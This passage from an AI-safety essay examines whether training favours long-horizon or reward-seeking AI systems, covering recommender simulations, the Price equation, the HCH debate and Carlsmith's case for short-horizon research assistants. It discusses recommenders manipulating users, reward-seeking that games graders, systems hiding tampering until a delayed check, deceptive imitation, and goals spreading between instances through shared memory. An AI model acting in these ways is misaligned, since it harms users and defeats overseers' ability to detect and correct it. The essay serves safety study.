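The researchers then simulated a news service that recommends articles. Showing one type of user an article on some topic made that type more interested in the topic. Users who liked what they saw used the service more, and others gradually left. The recommender's task was to predict clicks, which it could do better either by learning what people liked or by ending up with more predictable users.

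An outer loop that ranked 20 recommenders by accuracy every ten steps made predictions improve faster, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop changed users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. Below 60%, the outer loop led to less change, so only fairly capable recommenders seem to have improved their accuracy by changing users. Context swapping did not work well in this experiment. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would change users, it cannot show how strong the effect is on real news sites.

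Real training has outer loops too. *Non-myopia stories* points out that engineers act as one when they adjust a training setup and keep what works best, although it is unclear whether this selection is strong enough to matter. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives examples from everyday use. A customer may give the next job to the AI instance that completed the last one, and a platform may cut off an instance that breaks a rule. The horizon of such selection depends on when the customer decides, so a customer who waits a month before rehiring favors instances whose work still looks good by then.

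### Which traits spread during training

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states the general principle that training favors a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behavior that gets it selected. Soubki and colleagues express a version of this as an equation, which turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in trait level = Cov(ω, s)

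Here s measures how strongly an output shows some trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of that output. The covariance, Cov, is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely. A second term covers traits measured inside the model, where the same output can score differently after an update. The reward does not have to be defined in terms of the trait.

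The same arithmetic describes Christiano's example if s is 1 for a long-term system and 0 for a short-term one. The first round of checks multiplies the long-term systems' share by 1.90 and the short-term systems' share by 0.95. The covariance is 0.045, so the long-term share rises from 5% to about 9.5%. The equation also implies that selection cannot spread a trait that no output has.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a hint from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in a later test. The equation closely predicted how this tendency grew.

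Training did not directly reward the model for following hints, but following them helped because the hints were right half the time, while a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training reinforces useful shortcuts than that it spreads traits with no benefit of their own.

If an AI system trains on 100 kinds of task, a trick for spreadsheets helps with one, while reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants and doing it, helps with all 100. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to propose that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

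Most arguments about why a trait spreads are still qualitative. In December 2026, Apollo Research, with coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published the Trait Selection Decomposition framework, which quantifies training pressures so that researchers can compare and test such arguments. Researchers could test the idea about variety directly by training some copies of a model on few kinds of task and others on many, with the same total computing, and comparing how closely the copies follow their graders.

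Varied training might favor reward-seekers over systems with long-term goals. Redwood Research argues that a system with a hidden long-term goal needs extra reasoning to seek reward only while doing so serves that goal. If training never uses that reasoning, it may fade and leave an ordinary reward-seeker. This weakens only the last step of Christiano's argument. If developers check for tampering after a month, a system that cares about its reward over a month has enough reason to hide tampering. Late checks therefore favor a horizon as long as the delay, but not obviously a longer one.

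### Whether the whole becomes far-sighted

Barak and Edelman want people to keep making the long-term decisions. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger made a more ambitious proposal, in which a powerful AI does far-sighted work itself but has a short-sighted goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who is much more pessimistic about AI safety, disputed the proposal in the comments.

Hubinger's main example is an imaginary organization called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person receives a question and can pass parts of it to assistants, each of whom is a copy of that person with assistants of their own. Such an organization could plan very long projects, but it would be far too inefficient to run. Hubinger would instead train an AI to output the answer HCH would give. The AI may have to think about the distant future to do this, but its only goal is to match HCH's answer,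 so in Hubinger's view it has no reason to deceive anyone.

Yudkowsky objected that far-reaching work requires foresight even when it is divided among short-sighted parts. The participants discussed the example of designing microscopic machines that have to function over hours and days. One participant summarized the objection as a kind of conservation law. If a plan reliably produces chosen effects far in the future, something must have reasoned about those effects. If none of the parts did, the assembly of parts did, and it is a far-sighted reasoner. Yudkowsky endorsed this summary, and Hubinger agreed with it but replied that the proposal was for one model with a limited goal, not an assembly.

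The power grid simulated by Philpott and colleagues shows why both can be partly right. With the right continuation value, its 24 one-hour decisions were together as far-sighted as a single daily plan. They posed no risk of deception, because the continuation value reflected only the costs of generating power and leaving demand unserved. A group of short-sighted systems can therefore be far-sighted together without being deceptive, but only if the source of its foresight, which is HCH in Hubinger's proposal, gives deception no value.

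Another objection was that deception and planning come from the same kind of reasoning, so an imitation accurate enough to copy HCH's planning would also copy any deception, while a less accurate one might lose both. Hubinger proposed imitating something that would not deceive. Yudkowsky replied that real imitations would be imperfect, and that their flaws would become deadly once the copies did vast amounts of work.

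Hubinger accepted this criticism of a model that merely behaves like a person, because such a model could have a different goal that produces similar behavior. The proposal needs a model whose actual goal is to match the answer, so it needs myopic cognition, not just myopic training. Hubinger thinks such a goal is simple enough for training to find, but the discussion included no experiment that would show this.

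Hubinger also doubted that HCH would be capable enough, and suggested harder targets. The AI could look for the hypothesis with the highest product of plausibility, as judged by HCH, and fit to the data. In another of Hubinger's suggestions, AI safety via market making, the AI might exploit weaknesses in human approval. Hubinger considered this a serious problem, but less bad than deception.

### Short-horizon systems for safety research

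Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a report on whether AI systems will fake good behavior to gain power, thinks developers will face strong pressure to train systems with long-term goals, because companies want higher profits next year as well as good answers today. Even safety training has to account for long-term effects, because a developer wants a model to refuse to help build a bomb whether it would explode tomorrow or in ten years.

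Carlsmith nevertheless argues that safety research could rely heavily on short-horizon systems. These systems could write papers under close supervision, run brief experiments, look for bugs and try to break into test systems. People could judge much of this work soon after it is done.

Some research may require plans that no person could make. Carlsmith suggests that short-sighted AIs could still help, because recognizing a good plan is often easier than inventing one. Suppose you want to earn a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, but don't know how. An AI suggests one step at a time and seeks only your immediate approval of each one. If you can tell good steps from bad ones, and the AI cannot seize control of how you reward it, its best strategy is to suggest steps that lead to the money. The AI then provides superhuman planning without having a long-term goal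 of its own to protect.

The owner's judgment has to be very good, though. If a plan takes 50 steps and the owner has a 1% chance of misjudging each one, the chance of making no mistakes is about 61%. Later steps can correct some mistakes, but not all. Carlsmith points out that if such an AI fools its owner, the likely result is a plan that looks good but doesn't work, rather than a plan to take over the world.

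The example also involves only one owner. If 1,000 owners receive similar advice to buy the same scarce chips, every step can look legal, ethical and profitable to the person who approves it, even though most of the plans will fail.

Carlsmith lists four reasons to remain worried:

- People may be unable to check the hardest tasks that safety requires.
- Developers may not know how to build a system that has only short-term goals.
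- Someone could easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one.
- Systems trained directly on long-term goals may simply work better, so competitors would use them.

The third problem is worse in a large group of systems, because the change may happen without a person causing it. Redwood Research warns that one instance might adopt an ambitious goal by chance, or because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task, and then pass the goal on through shared memory. If each of 10,000 instances independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of adopting such a goal, the probability that at least one would do so would be about 63%. Separate memories would make the goal harder to spread, but instances working on parts of a long project need some way to learn what the others have done.
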